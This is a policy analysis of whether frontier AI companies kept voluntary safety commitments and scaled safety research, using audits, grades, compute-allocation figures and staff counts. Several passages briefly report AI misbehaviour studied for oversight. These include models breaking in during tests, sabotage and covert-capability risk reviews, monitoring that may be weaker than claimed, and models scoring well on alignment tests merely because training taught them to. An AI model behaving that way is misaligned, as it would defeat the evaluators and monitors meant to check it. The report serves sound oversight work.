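| Does it take steps to protect children? | 11 |
| Does it take steps to advance privacy? | 10 |
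| Does it empower its trust and safety teams? | 2 |

Google was the only company to get all four points. OpenAI, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Salesforce got three each, and Anthropic, Apple and IBM got two. Anthropic missed the other two because the researchers found no relevant evidence on privacy or on the authority of its trust and safety team. The overall score of 55% is a poor guide to safety research, since three of the four points have little to do with it.

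The first question is more relevant, but the standard was low. A company had to produce safety research, or tools for building safeguards and testing models. Scale AI qualified with WMDP, its test of knowledge useful for making weapons, and Salesforce qualified with published research and a free library of auditing tools. Adobe's work on fairness did not count. A company with one suitable benchmark got the same point as a company with a large research department. A company that halved its safety staff while its models improved would have kept its point.

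The commitment doesn't specify how much companies must do, so the researchers could hardly have required more of them. They described all four parts as exceptionally broad and gave credit for constructive steps even where a company's other conduct conflicted with them. Meta, for example, got the point on children for working with two child-protection organisations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

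The text signed in July 2023 applied only to models more powerful than any then released, while the September version applied to models more powerful than the signatory's own best. Wang and colleagues scored each company's flagship model at the end of 2024 without checking whether it met either description, so a company with a fairly weak flagship could argue that some of the promises did not yet apply to it. The researchers thought that future commitments should specify what kind of company they apply to and what evidence would be sufficient, and should require a public report on progress, perhaps after six months.

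### Who published a safety framework

The companies that signed in Seoul in May 2024 promised to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit of February 2025, and this promise is much easier to check. According to METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, twelve of the twenty signatories had published one as of December 2025. Sixteen of the twenty signed originally, and four joined after the Seoul summit.

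| | Original sixteen | Joined later |
|---|---|---|
| Published a framework | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI | Magic, Nvidia |
| Published something narrower | IBM, Samsung | |
| Published nothing of the kind | Inflection AI, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI | 01.AI, Minimax |

IBM summarised its existing AI governance practices, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. METR counts neither as a full framework for severe risks, though a more generous judge might give Samsung some credit.

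Ten of the original sixteen developers kept the promise. At least two of the others still hadn't kept it well over a year after the deadline. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which used evidence collected up to 3 June 2026, found no published framework at Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) and advised Mistral to publish a full one.

The usual excuse for a low score doesn't apply to these companies, because they promised to publish their frameworks and an unpublished one does not fulfil that promise. But publication is the easiest part of the Seoul commitments. The companies also promised to set thresholds and stay below them, and no list of documents can confirm that they do. METR warns that it does not endorse the contents of the frameworks it lists.

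### Grading the frameworks

The AI Safety Index grades the quality of what companies have published and their wider conduct. In the July 2026 edition, seven experts graded nine companies. The Institute's staff collected evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, using public documents, test results and a questionnaire in which companies could disclose unpublished information. Each expert then graded the areas from A to F against an absolute standard, and the Institute averaged the grades.

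The grades below come from the Future of Life Institute's scorecard. They leave out current harms and governance, two areas less relevant to the promises made in Seoul.

| Company | Overall | Safety frameworks | Risk assessment | Information sharing | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B− | C+ | B+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C+ | B− | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C+ | B− | D |
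| Meta | D+ | C− | D+ | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | D− | D− | F | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | F | D | F |
| xAI | F | D | D− | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F | D− | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F | D− | F |

No company got better than a B− for its framework. The experts complained that thresholds lacked numbers, audits were not really independent, and it was unclear who makes the final decision. They advised OpenAI to stop its leaders from overruling its Safety Advisory Group, and could not tell which body inside Google DeepMind had the power to halt a release against the executives' wishes. At xAI, they found no procedure linking a crossed threshold to a decision about deployment. A company like that has kept the Seoul promise to publish a framework, but the framework does little of what the promise was meant to achieve.

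Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D− for frameworks, although neither has published one. The Institute explains that their ratings largely reflect Chinese regulation. The grades therefore depend partly on the rules a company works under and are not scores for keeping promises. Alibaba did not sign the Seoul commitments.

"Existential safety", the area closest to long-term safety research, concerns whether a company could keep very capable AI under control. The experts acknowledged some constructive work, including Anthropic's filters and Google DeepMind's promises on monitoring, but judged it "entirely inadequate". They also questioned the industry's reliance on interpretability and on reading models' written reasoning, because detecting a problem does not prevent it.

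OpenAI scored 83.3% in Wang and colleagues' audit but got only a C here. The results are compatible because Wang and colleagues checked whether companies had kept some rather weak promises, while the Institute's experts judged whether their conduct was good enough. The assessments were also about a year and a half apart, and in that time Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta weakened or dropped promises to pause. The experts called this a "moving goalpost" that had undermined safety frameworks throughout the industry. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presented the findings as a sign that the companies' voluntary system was eroding before governments had built a lasting replacement.

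Small changes in the grades deserve little attention. OpenAI fell from a C+ to a C with a score of 2.28, when 2.3 would have kept it at C+. Each expert decides how much weight to give each indicator, and the Institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether the panel agreed. The Institute campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, and several of the experts are prominent critics of the companies. A panel with other views might well have given higher grades, though it would be hard to dispute that Mistral had no framework.

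### Disputes over compliance

Several companies have published accounts of how they kept the White House commitments, and Wang and colleagues rejected some of them. Meta said it had met the commitment to share information with governments and other companies by publishing details of its models' abilities and limits. The researchers counted this as public reporting, a separate commitment, and gave credit for sharing only if the information went beyond what was already public. Salesforce pointed to its bug bounty programme but did not state that the programme covers its AI systems. The commitments provided nobody to settle these disagreements over what their wording requires. The researchers praised a web page on which Anthropic lists each of its commitments next to what it has done about it, but they did not endorse Anthropic's view that those actions are enough.

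In an October 2026 dispute over Anthropic's changes to its promises, Nathan Calvin, a campaigner on AI policy, published nine criticisms of the company. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces them along with Dario Amodei's reply. One criticism was that Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause. Another was that it had written a second, weaker document, a "frontier compliance framework", with no binding provisions on models used inside the company. If the weaker document is the one regulators enforce under laws such as California's, the stronger one remains voluntary.

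Calvin also objected to a letter in which Anthropic told Congress that its models' break-ins during tests were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration rather than as evidence of misaligned goals. Anthropic later retreated from that statement.

In a long reply, Amodei defended the two changes to Anthropic's rules as necessary for flexibility and accepted that the company could have handled the letter better. He also listed sacrifices Anthropic had made for safety in the past year, including its support for California's law and its strict biological filters, and argued that they far outweighed Calvin's list. Mowshowitz agrees that the sacrifices were substantial. But they don't settle whether Anthropic kept its earlier promises. A company that rewrites its own policy can comply with every version, so an auditor who checks only the current text will miss what Calvin complained about.

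Anthropic first released models with filters against help with biological weapons in May 2025. In its August 2026 Risk Report, it disclosed that the filters had not run on its contractors' conversations with the models until April 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* described this as more serious than anything else in the report, although most news coverage led with the company's rating of misalignment.

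Contractors are presumably less likely to build a weapon than anonymous members of the public, and Anthropic reported the failure itself, in a document its own policy requires. Still, for eleven months anyone auditing Anthropic from its published documents, however carefully, would have credited it with a safeguard that was not fully in place.

### Reviews with inside access

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports using material that the public cannot see. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied redacted and unredacted drafts of the report, in which it argued that the risk of sabotage by its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible.

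The next report, from February 2026, claimed that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or weaker models automating research was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported this claim, which is a criticism of the argument rather than a finding that the risk was high. A checklist based on public documents can record that a company published a risk assessment, but it cannot easily show whether the conclusion follows from the evidence.

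The October 2026 review examines a more basic question, whether Anthropic's models might cause a catastrophe by acting against people's wishes. Anthropic had raised its rating of this risk from "very low" in February to "low" in August. Its August report sets out the case as a chain of eight claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning abilities to do harm unnoticed. Others are that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe if some misalignment existed.

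In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) made a best guess that the risk was indeed low, mainly because they thought the models were not capable enough to cause such harm. They put less trust in the company's alignment training and safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

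This kind of agreement is much less reassuring than the headline implies. If good alignment training made the models safe, the next model might be safe for the same reason. But Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind had expected the argument that models are safe because they are weak to stop applying soon.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their October review as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal report. They read a fuller account by the company but did not examine its systems themselves. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any passage but did neither, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions during Anthropic's check of the text.

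METR had much more data, and different terms, for its November assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic could remove confidential information, but METR could disclose the removals and say whether its findings depended on the missing information. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, which lets readers see that they have to take most of the assessment on trust.

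Anthropic was less sure in private than in its public August report that the acceleration was below a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes the private version: "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." The public statement was defensible, because Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2 and the company thought that estimate more likely to be too high than too low. But the statement left out Anthropic's doubt about whether it had reached its own threshold.

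Inside access also raises the question of whether the evaluator is independent. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would have to withdraw from an audit, and adds that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has.

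The objection about authority is the strongest. Amodei has compared reviewers placed inside AI companies to the supervisors that governments station in banks, but a bank cannot end its supervision when it dislikes the results. METR's unfavourable verdicts weaken the objection about social ties. In 2026, METR rejected the support for one of Anthropic's conclusions and found the evidence for another far from adequate. Friendly reviewers might still be too gentle in ways that outsiders cannot detect, particularly when the client decides which evidence they may publish.

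Even a fully independent reviewer would lack an agreed way to judge the evidence. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) points out that companies do not make standardised claims about risk that others could clearly confirm or refute, and that there is no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. A company may report good results on alignment tests because its training taught the model to do well on those tests. Cotra therefore thinks that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, and that companies should publish the evidence itself so that many researchers can debate what it means. Anthropic's redactions in November suggest that competition will discourage companies from doing so.

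## Whether safety research has in fact grown with capability

Developers publish even less about how much safety research they do than about how risky their models are. They almost certainly do far more of it than they did in 2016, when the IEEE committee asked for "significantly more effort". Nobody outside the companies can tell whether safety research takes up a larger share of their work, because no frontier developer appears to have published that share for more than one date.

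Capability growth is much better documented. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, combines many benchmarks into a single index and found that the best score began rising 90% faster in April 2024. More recently, METR estimated that Anthropic has been improving its models about twice as fast as before. According to a summary by Globaia, METR attributed roughly 80% of that speed-up to AI's help with research and ruled out faster growth in training compute as a cause. OpenAI and Anthropic have also published their models' pretraining loss over several years, Anthropic's in Kaplan (2026), *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Neither seems to have published a comparable series for safety research.

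### Money

The available breakdowns of developers' spending do not list safety separately. Epoch AI divides the costs of Anthropic and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, into computing for R&D, other computing, staff and everything else, though it cannot separate out staff costs for Anthropic. In late 2025 Anthropic's optimistic projection for the year was a loss of $5.2 billion before interest, tax and depreciation, on revenue of $4.5 billion, which implies costs of nearly $10 billion. An outsider cannot tell from these figures whether the company spent $1 billion or $100 million on safety research.

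In *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), Anthropic explains that it keeps safety and interpretability research in-house because the work has "for-profit value" as well as public benefit, so even its own accountants might struggle to separate safety spending from commercial spending. The announcement is about a new fund, to which Anthropic is committing 5% of its shares, subject to stockholders' approval. The board can add 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline. The sum is large and grows with the company, but the uses Anthropic mentions are donations to nonprofits, payments to particular groups of people and help for workers whom AI displaces. The fund could pay for outside safety research, though Anthropic has not promised that it will.

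Grants to outside researchers are easier to see. In December 2023 OpenAI announced $10 million in grants for research on aligning superhuman systems, partly with money from Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive. In February 2026 it gave $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, a fund created by the UK's AI Security Institute. OpenAI's annualised revenue grew from about $2 billion to over $20 billion between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, according to its finance chief, Sarah Friar. These grants don't show that its giving kept pace with revenue, but grants are probably a small part of what OpenAI spends on safety.

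### OpenAI's pledge of 20% of its computing power

OpenAI made the clearest numerical promise in July 2023, when it set up a "Superalignment" team to find ways to control AI systems more intelligent than people. Its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the researcher Jan Leike led the team. OpenAI promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years".

The team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the team and moving them elsewhere in the company. Goldman (2024) cites a Bloomberg report that the team's work would become part of broader research efforts. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

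In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the team who said it had never received anything close to 20%. The team's quarterly allocations were far below the promised level, and managers routinely turned down its requests for extra "flex" capacity between quarterly reviews. Five of the sources said the shortage grew worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to remove Sam Altman as chief executive and Altman returned within days. Another said it had existed from the start. All spoke anonymously, and some feared losing their jobs or their shares.

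The team got only around 1–2% of the company's computing power, on the oldest hardware, according to Tech Brew's summary of a 2026 New Yorker report.

The pledge was also badly worded. One of Kahn's sources said OpenAI never told the team how to calculate the 20%. If the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023 could do 100 units of work a year, the source's three possible readings would give the team very different amounts.

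| Reading | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% every year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| 5% every year | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| 2% at first, most of it at the end | 2 | 2 | 2 | 14 | 20 |

Under the last interpretation, a team that received 1–2% in its first year was roughly on schedule, and nobody could have proved before July 2027 that OpenAI had broken the promise. Few readers of the announcement would have understood it that way.

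The words "secured to date" fixed the pledge to OpenAI's computing power in 2023. Friar reported that the company's capacity rose from 0.2 gigawatts that year to about 1.9 in 2025. A fifth of the 2023 figure is 0.04 gigawatts, or around 2% of the capacity two years later. The baseline may have been higher, since "secured" could include chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet installed. Keeping the promise in full would still have given safety a rapidly shrinking share of the company's computing power.

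OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions. In reply to Leike, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman wrote that the company had to "keep elevating our safety work to match the stakes of each new model". This is close to the IEEE committee's advice, but Altman and Brockman were describing a different kind of work, with much more emphasis on testing models in development than on theoretical methods for making future ones safe.

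That summer, several US senators asked OpenAI whether it would honour the pledge. The company replied that it had committed at least 20% of the computing power to AI safety over a number of years, and that the pledge had always meant safety efforts across the company rather than one team. The 2023 announcement had described a much narrower purpose, "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment". Under the later description, OpenAI could count the computing power it used to test a product or run its filters. It does not appear to have published figures showing whether it met either version.

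OpenAI has reorganised its safety work several times since. It closed a team that advised on readiness for AGI in October 2024, and in February 2026 it disbanded a small "mission alignment" team set up in 2024. Tech Brew reports that when the New Yorker asked to speak to researchers working on existential safety, a company representative replied, "That's not, like, a thing." The remark is weak evidence about how much research OpenAI does. In 2025, the company published work with the evaluator Apollo Research on training models not to scheme against their operators. But the reorganisations make it harder to follow any one budget or group of staff from year to year.

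### Anthropic's 6%

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, gives the newest figure for the share of computing power used for safety. Safety work used about 6% of the company's AI R&D compute between 13 and 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. Research led by AI agents used about 12%.

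Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing a number that critics can use against it. But the number covers only one week, and the company classified the work itself. Without a figure for an earlier year, nobody can calculate a trend. If Anthropic's R&D compute tripled in the preceding year, roughly as fast as OpenAI's total capacity was growing, the amount used for safety fell only if its share a year earlier was above 18%. Such a steep fall in the share seems unlikely, so the amount has probably risen, though the share could have moved in either direction.

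Scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety had called for one third of R&D spending to go to safety. Safety received 6% of the computing power used for R&D. Computing power is only part of spending, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but the gap is large. If other R&D kept using 94 units of computing power, safety would need 47 units instead of 6 to reach one third, nearly eight times as much.

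Anthropic's main caveat is that safety research usually needs less computing power than training a frontier model, so the share doesn't measure total effort, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report. The caveat is fair, since researchers can learn a good deal about how models work from small ones, and safety's share of Anthropic's researchers may be well above 6%. But some safety research does need a lot of computing power. The more ambitious projects of Leike's team, for example, stalled for lack of chips.

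Anthropic argued that computing power has an advantage over the other measures because it is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research, in a passage that Wheatley (2026) quotes in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*. An auditor can check how a company used its chips more easily than where its staff directed their attention. Anthropic plans to have outside evaluators monitor figures like these. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, wants every frontier company to report regularly how it divides its computing power between AI R&D, safety R&D and customers, with independent auditors checking the reports.

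The choice of total makes a big difference in such a report. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives an invented example of a company before and after it slows down.

| Use of computing power | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities R&D | 64% | 19% |
| Other R&D, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Filters and similar safeguards | 4% | 11% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
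| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Before the change, other R&D makes up 4% of all computing power and about 6% of that used for R&D (4 out of 68), and a company that included the safeguards could advertise 8%. Afterwards, other R&D makes up 37% of R&D computing power (11 out of 30), more than the scientists' one third. Most of that increase comes from cutting capabilities research. The computing power for other R&D grows less than threefold, while its share of R&D grows about sixfold.

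The companies and their auditors would also have to agree on what counts as safety. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, think the boundary is too fuzzy for any definition to identify exactly which work improves capabilities. They would rather count some harmless work as capabilities research than let a company pass off capabilities research as something else. A company that classified its work this way would report a lower safety share than one that counted doubtful cases as safety. Anthropic's 6% could therefore be a cautious or a generous figure, depending on the classification rules it wrote for itself.

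### Staff

No frontier developer seems to publish a regular count of its safety researchers, so most of the evidence comes from departures. Those who had left OpenAI by August 2024 included its co-founder John Schulman, who had taken over its alignment work after Leike, and seven other researchers named by Fortune (2024). Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left that April, told the magazine that about 30 people had once worked on AGI safety at the company and that only around 16 remained.

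That is one former employee's estimate, and some people who left OpenAI continued safety research elsewhere, including Leike and Schulman, who both went to Anthropic. In November 2026, Anthropic announced that it was moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security. This is a substantial increase, but the company didn't say how many would do research rather than build protections, or what share of its technical staff they represent.

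Stephen McAleese has twice estimated the size of the safety research field as a whole, the second time in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*. He listed the organisations that do this research, including teams at the large developers, and estimated the full-time staff of each. His totals were about 300 people doing technical safety research in 2022 and about 600 in 2025. These figures are rough and leave out many academics who work on related problems under another name. They suggest growth of about 26% a year, which is fast for a research field but much slower than the growth in developers' computing power.

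A company cannot hire researchers as fast as it buys chips, so it would be fairer to compare its safety researchers with its other research staff. Outsiders generally don't know the size of either group.

### Papers

The easiest way to measure safety research is to count papers. The Emerging Technology Observatory, a project at Georgetown University, used software to identify AI safety research in a large database of publications. It found about 30,000 articles from 2017 to 2022, about 2% of all AI research. The yearly number rose by 315% over that period.

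The share of papers about safety probably rose during those years. Stanford University's AI Index, using data from Georgetown, found that the yearly number of AI publications nearly tripled between 2010 and 2022. Safety papers more than quadrupled in less than half that time. This is the best evidence that safety's share has grown on any measure, but it covers researchers worldwide, mostly at universities, and ends before the current generation of models.

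Counts of safety papers from developers are much smaller because they use a narrower definition. Researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, looked for papers from three leading developers, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, about making AI systems unlikely to cause large-scale accidents or misuse. They found 80 between January 2022 and July 2024, or fewer than three a month for all three companies combined.

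| What grew | Period | Total growth | Average growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's computing capacity | 2023–2025 | 9.5-fold | 3.1-fold |
| AI safety papers worldwide | 2017–2022 | 4.2-fold | 1.3-fold |
| Technical safety researchers worldwide | 2022–2025 | 2-fold | 1.3-fold |

The figures in the table cover different periods, and it would be unreasonable to expect papers or researchers to multiply as fast as chips. The same number of researchers may also learn more if each now has far more computing power. But the table shows that safety research has not kept pace with capability in the simplest sense, where twice the computing power would mean twice the researchers or papers.

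Paper counts also treat a breakthrough and a minor result equally, and leave out work that a company doesn't publish. In December 2023, when Leike's team was already short of computing power, it published one of its best-known papers, on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Anthropic finished significant safety research in October 2026 and initially published only a paragraph about it.

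### What companies report about their own research

That paragraph is in *Previous goals*, an archive that is part of Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap. Anthropic published the roadmap in February 2026 and keeps a dated record of changes. By late October it had completed or retired five of the original goals.

| Goal | First target date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Start ambitious security research | 1 April 2026 | Began two projects by 2 April; "broadly" achieved their later goals by 30 September |
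| Study how long to keep customers' data | 1 April 2026 | Finished the study on 29 March; set no further goal |
| Publish proposals for policymakers | 1 July 2026 | Done by 8 July |
| Beat outside experts at getting past its own filters | 1 January 2027 | Done on 6 October 2026 |
| Check models and training data against Claude's constitution | 1 October 2026 | Retired on 19 October 2026 |

For the goal about filters, Anthropic compared its automated system with its bug bounty participants on eight questions about biological weapons, each tested against three generations of filters. The system won 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied the other. It took one or two days to do work that had taken weeks or months in the bounty program. Anthropic set the test and judged the result, but it had published the test in advance.

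The goal of one of the security projects changed over time. The project was meant to try out extreme security practices, such as networks cut off from the internet. In May, Anthropic postponed its first phase from 15 May to 30 September to put the resources into more immediate security improvements, and said it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. By October it had built prototypes and planned to run some models in isolated environments soon, but it had set aside the physical security controls in the original plan.

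The retired goal was the closest to alignment research. Anthropic had promised to check a sample of its training data against its constitution, which describes how it wants Claude to behave, and to thoroughly test its arguments that its models are aligned. It stopped the routine data checks because they found nothing that other reviews had missed. It tested its arguments, "though not as extensively as we had intended". In the same month, METR's reviewers found the company's evidence on misalignment far from adequate.

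Anthropic's current roadmap has dated goals for security, safeguards, monitoring and policy, but none for alignment. The company says it is taking more time to consider which goals work best for alignment, and will publish more of its thinking later. The roadmap does include systematic alignment audits among the measures Anthropic expects to have in place by the time its models can automate research, which it thought could plausibly happen as soon as early 2027.

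The roadmap is a good record of whether Anthropic finished particular projects. It doesn't measure effort, because it includes no budget or staff numbers and because a company can keep meeting its goals while they get easier.

Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) is the first of a planned annual series on how well the company serves the public. The first of its five parts covers the technical problems of AI safety, and defines success as being able to develop and deploy powerful AI "without severe, irreversible harms". This is a sensible aim, but it describes a result, and a company could do more research every year without getting closer to it. In the foreword, Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, mentions more than 33,000 serious software flaws that people found with Claude's help. That work uses AI to protect other software, which is different from research into making AI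 safe.

Companies from several countries also report to the OECD on how they follow the G7's Hiroshima code of conduct. The OECD opened this reporting system in February 2025, and its questionnaire has a section on research and investment in safety. Companies describe how they advance work on subjects such as security, fairness and explaining how models reach their answers, but they do not have to state how much they spend or how many people they employ on it. A company can therefore answer fully by listing projects and partnerships, and readers cannot tell from the list whether its effort rose. The OECD could fix this by also asking what share of R&D spending went to safety this year and last year, under a common definition.

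### Research done by AI agents

All these measures are becoming harder to interpret as AI systems do more of the research. IT之家 reports that Claude was leading about 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D work by August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic based this figure on a sample of about 15,000 tasks from its internal records. Claude studied how the company carried them out, and a separate Claude model graded how automated they were. A count of human researchers will increasingly understate how much safety and capabilities work gets done.

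*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, August 2026) is the best evidence that agents can do useful safety research. Agents working as alignment researchers at Anthropic reduced ten measurable failures, including deception and sycophancy, in small open models. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. Ren and colleagues found that sycophancy is worse in more capable models, so ordinary progress in capability would not have reduced it.

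With agents like these, a developer can expand some safety research by assigning more chips to it rather than spending years training people. But the agents had a score to improve for each of the ten failures, and many of the hardest questions, such as whether a model is hiding its goals, have no agreed score. If agents speed up only the measurable part of safety research, safety research could grow and still become a smaller share of all AI research.

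Suppose a company has 50 safety researchers and 950 other researchers, and AI agents make a researcher five times as productive. If the agents can help with only half of the safety research but all of the other research, the 50 safety researchers do the work of 150 (25 × 5 + 25) and the others do the work of 4,750. Safety research has tripled, but its share has fallen from 5% to about 3%. Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind expected AI to speed up both kinds of research at similar rates in the near term, which would keep the share about the same. The company could also maintain the share by giving safety research more agents.

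More agents produce more results for people to check. Anthropic's monitoring systems already flag about 100,000 records of agents' activity a week and pass only the 50 or so most urgent to a person, according to IT之家. This monitoring is a safeguard rather than research, but automated research is also limited by how much people can check. If a developer runs ten times as many safety experiments with the same number of people to judge them, its safety effort, measured by computing, will grow tenfold, but the amount it reliably learns may grow by much less.

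## Whether guidance causes the changes seen in practice

AI developers now publish safety frameworks, test their models for dangerous abilities and filter requests for help with weapons, none of which was common when the IEEE committee wrote its draft in 2016. Guidance recommended much of this, but that does not mean guidance caused it. If a developer hires testers after a government publishes advice on testing, the advice caused the hiring only if the developer would otherwise have hired fewer or hired them later. Researchers have to estimate what the developer would have done without the advice, usually from similar people or companies that the advice did not reach.

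A change in practice has many possible causes other than guidance. A law may require the change, or a company may expect such a law soon. Customers may ask for test results before they buy. An accident may expose a weakness, staff may threaten to leave, or a company may copy a rival to avoid looking careless. Some of these causes also produce guidance. After a serious accident, a government may publish advice in the same month that companies add safeguards, though the companies are responding to the accident, with little regard for the advice.

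### An experiment with a code of ethics

Researchers can rule out most of these rival explanations by choosing at random who sees a document, because the two groups should then differ only in whether they saw it. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, did this with the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body that intends its code as a basis for ethical decisions.

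The researchers recruited 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers in the United States with at least five years' experience. Each participant imagined having just joined a company as lead developer. The researchers told 90 participants that the company's culture rested on strong ethical standards. They told the other 78 that it rested on the ACM code, showed them a short version and gave them a link to the full text.

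Everyone then read eleven short dilemmas and, for each, chose between two actions or answered "unsure". The researchers took most of the dilemmas from questions that programmers had posted online, on matters such as collecting users' data, honesty to customers and the duty to report a problem. Two resembled well-known scandals. In one, based on a dispute between the self-driving car company Waymo and Uber, a developer could either copy company data to a personal drive to work on at home or stay late at the office.

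The code made no statistically significant difference to the answers on any vignette, among students or professionals. The result was the same when the researchers counted only students who had opened the full code or spent at least thirty seconds on the background page.

However, the sample was too small to rule out a useful effect, and the researchers could easily have missed a real effect of ten percentage points. The widest gap was among professionals on a vignette about intellectual property, where 71% of those who saw the code chose the first option, compared with 50% of those who didn't. A single comparison would show a gap that wide by chance about one time in forty. But the researchers made 22 comparisons, which raises the chance of at least one such gap to roughly 40%, so they were right not to count it as a finding.

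The experiment also measured what people said they would do. The comparison group had heard that the company valued ethics, so the experiment tested what a written code adds to a general appeal to ethics. Several earlier experiments in other professions found that people who had a code made fewer unethical decisions, while others found no effect.

Knowledge of a real scandal may matter more. One vignette was based on "Dieselgate", in which Volkswagen programmed cars to cut emissions only when they detected a test. None of the 19 students who mentioned the scandal said they would write such software, and students who did not mention it were more willing to. McNamara and colleagues suggest that reminding developers of notorious cases might work better than a code. The researchers did not assign this knowledge at random, though, so students who follow the news may differ in other ways.

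The result applies only partly to AI guidance, because individual developers rarely decide how much a laboratory spends on safety or whether it releases a model. A document might still influence those decisions by giving staff an argument to use with their managers or by becoming a mandatory company procedure. A questionnaire that each person answers alone could not detect either effect.

### Two environmental programmes

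Better evidence about whole companies comes from industries with longer records. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. By 1990 only 14% of Americans had a favourable opinion of the chemical industry, down from 30% a decade earlier. The industry's trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme that all its members had to adopt. It had ten principles and more than 100 management practices. But members set their own targets and assessed their own progress. The programme didn't require outside checks, and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

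In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox compared members with other chemical companies, using government records of toxic emissions from 3,606 plants between 1987 and 1996. They weighted the emissions by toxicity, estimated how much a plant of a given size and type would normally emit, and measured how far each plant was above or below that figure.

Members were dirtier than comparable companies when the programme began, and their position relative to the rest of the industry improved more slowly afterwards. When King and Lenox compared each company with itself over time, the difference was no longer significant, but that comparison relied only on the few companies that joined or left after 1990. They were therefore cautious about concluding that membership did harm, but more confident that members had not improved faster than other companies.

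The whole industry's toxic emissions fell by nearly half over the period. A member could have credited Responsible Care with a large improvement in its own figures, and only the comparison with non-members shows why that would be a mistake. The industry also began to improve faster after 1990, though members continued at about their old pace. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have had more effect on non-members, perhaps by drawing public attention to them. If so, comparing those who sign a document with those who don't can understate its effect.

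The second case, ISO 14001, is closer to AI standards. Launched in 1996, it takes the same approach to environmental matters that ISO/IEC 42001 takes to AI, and an outside auditor checks each certified plant every year. Setting up the management system and having it audited cost from $25,000 to more than $100,000 per plant.

Potoski and Prakash, in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (2005), studied 3,709 American plants, 151 of which were certified by the end of 2001. They measured the share of 2000 and 2001 that each plant spent in breach of clean-air rules, and estimated that certification reduced this share by about 7 percentage points, or 25 days a year.

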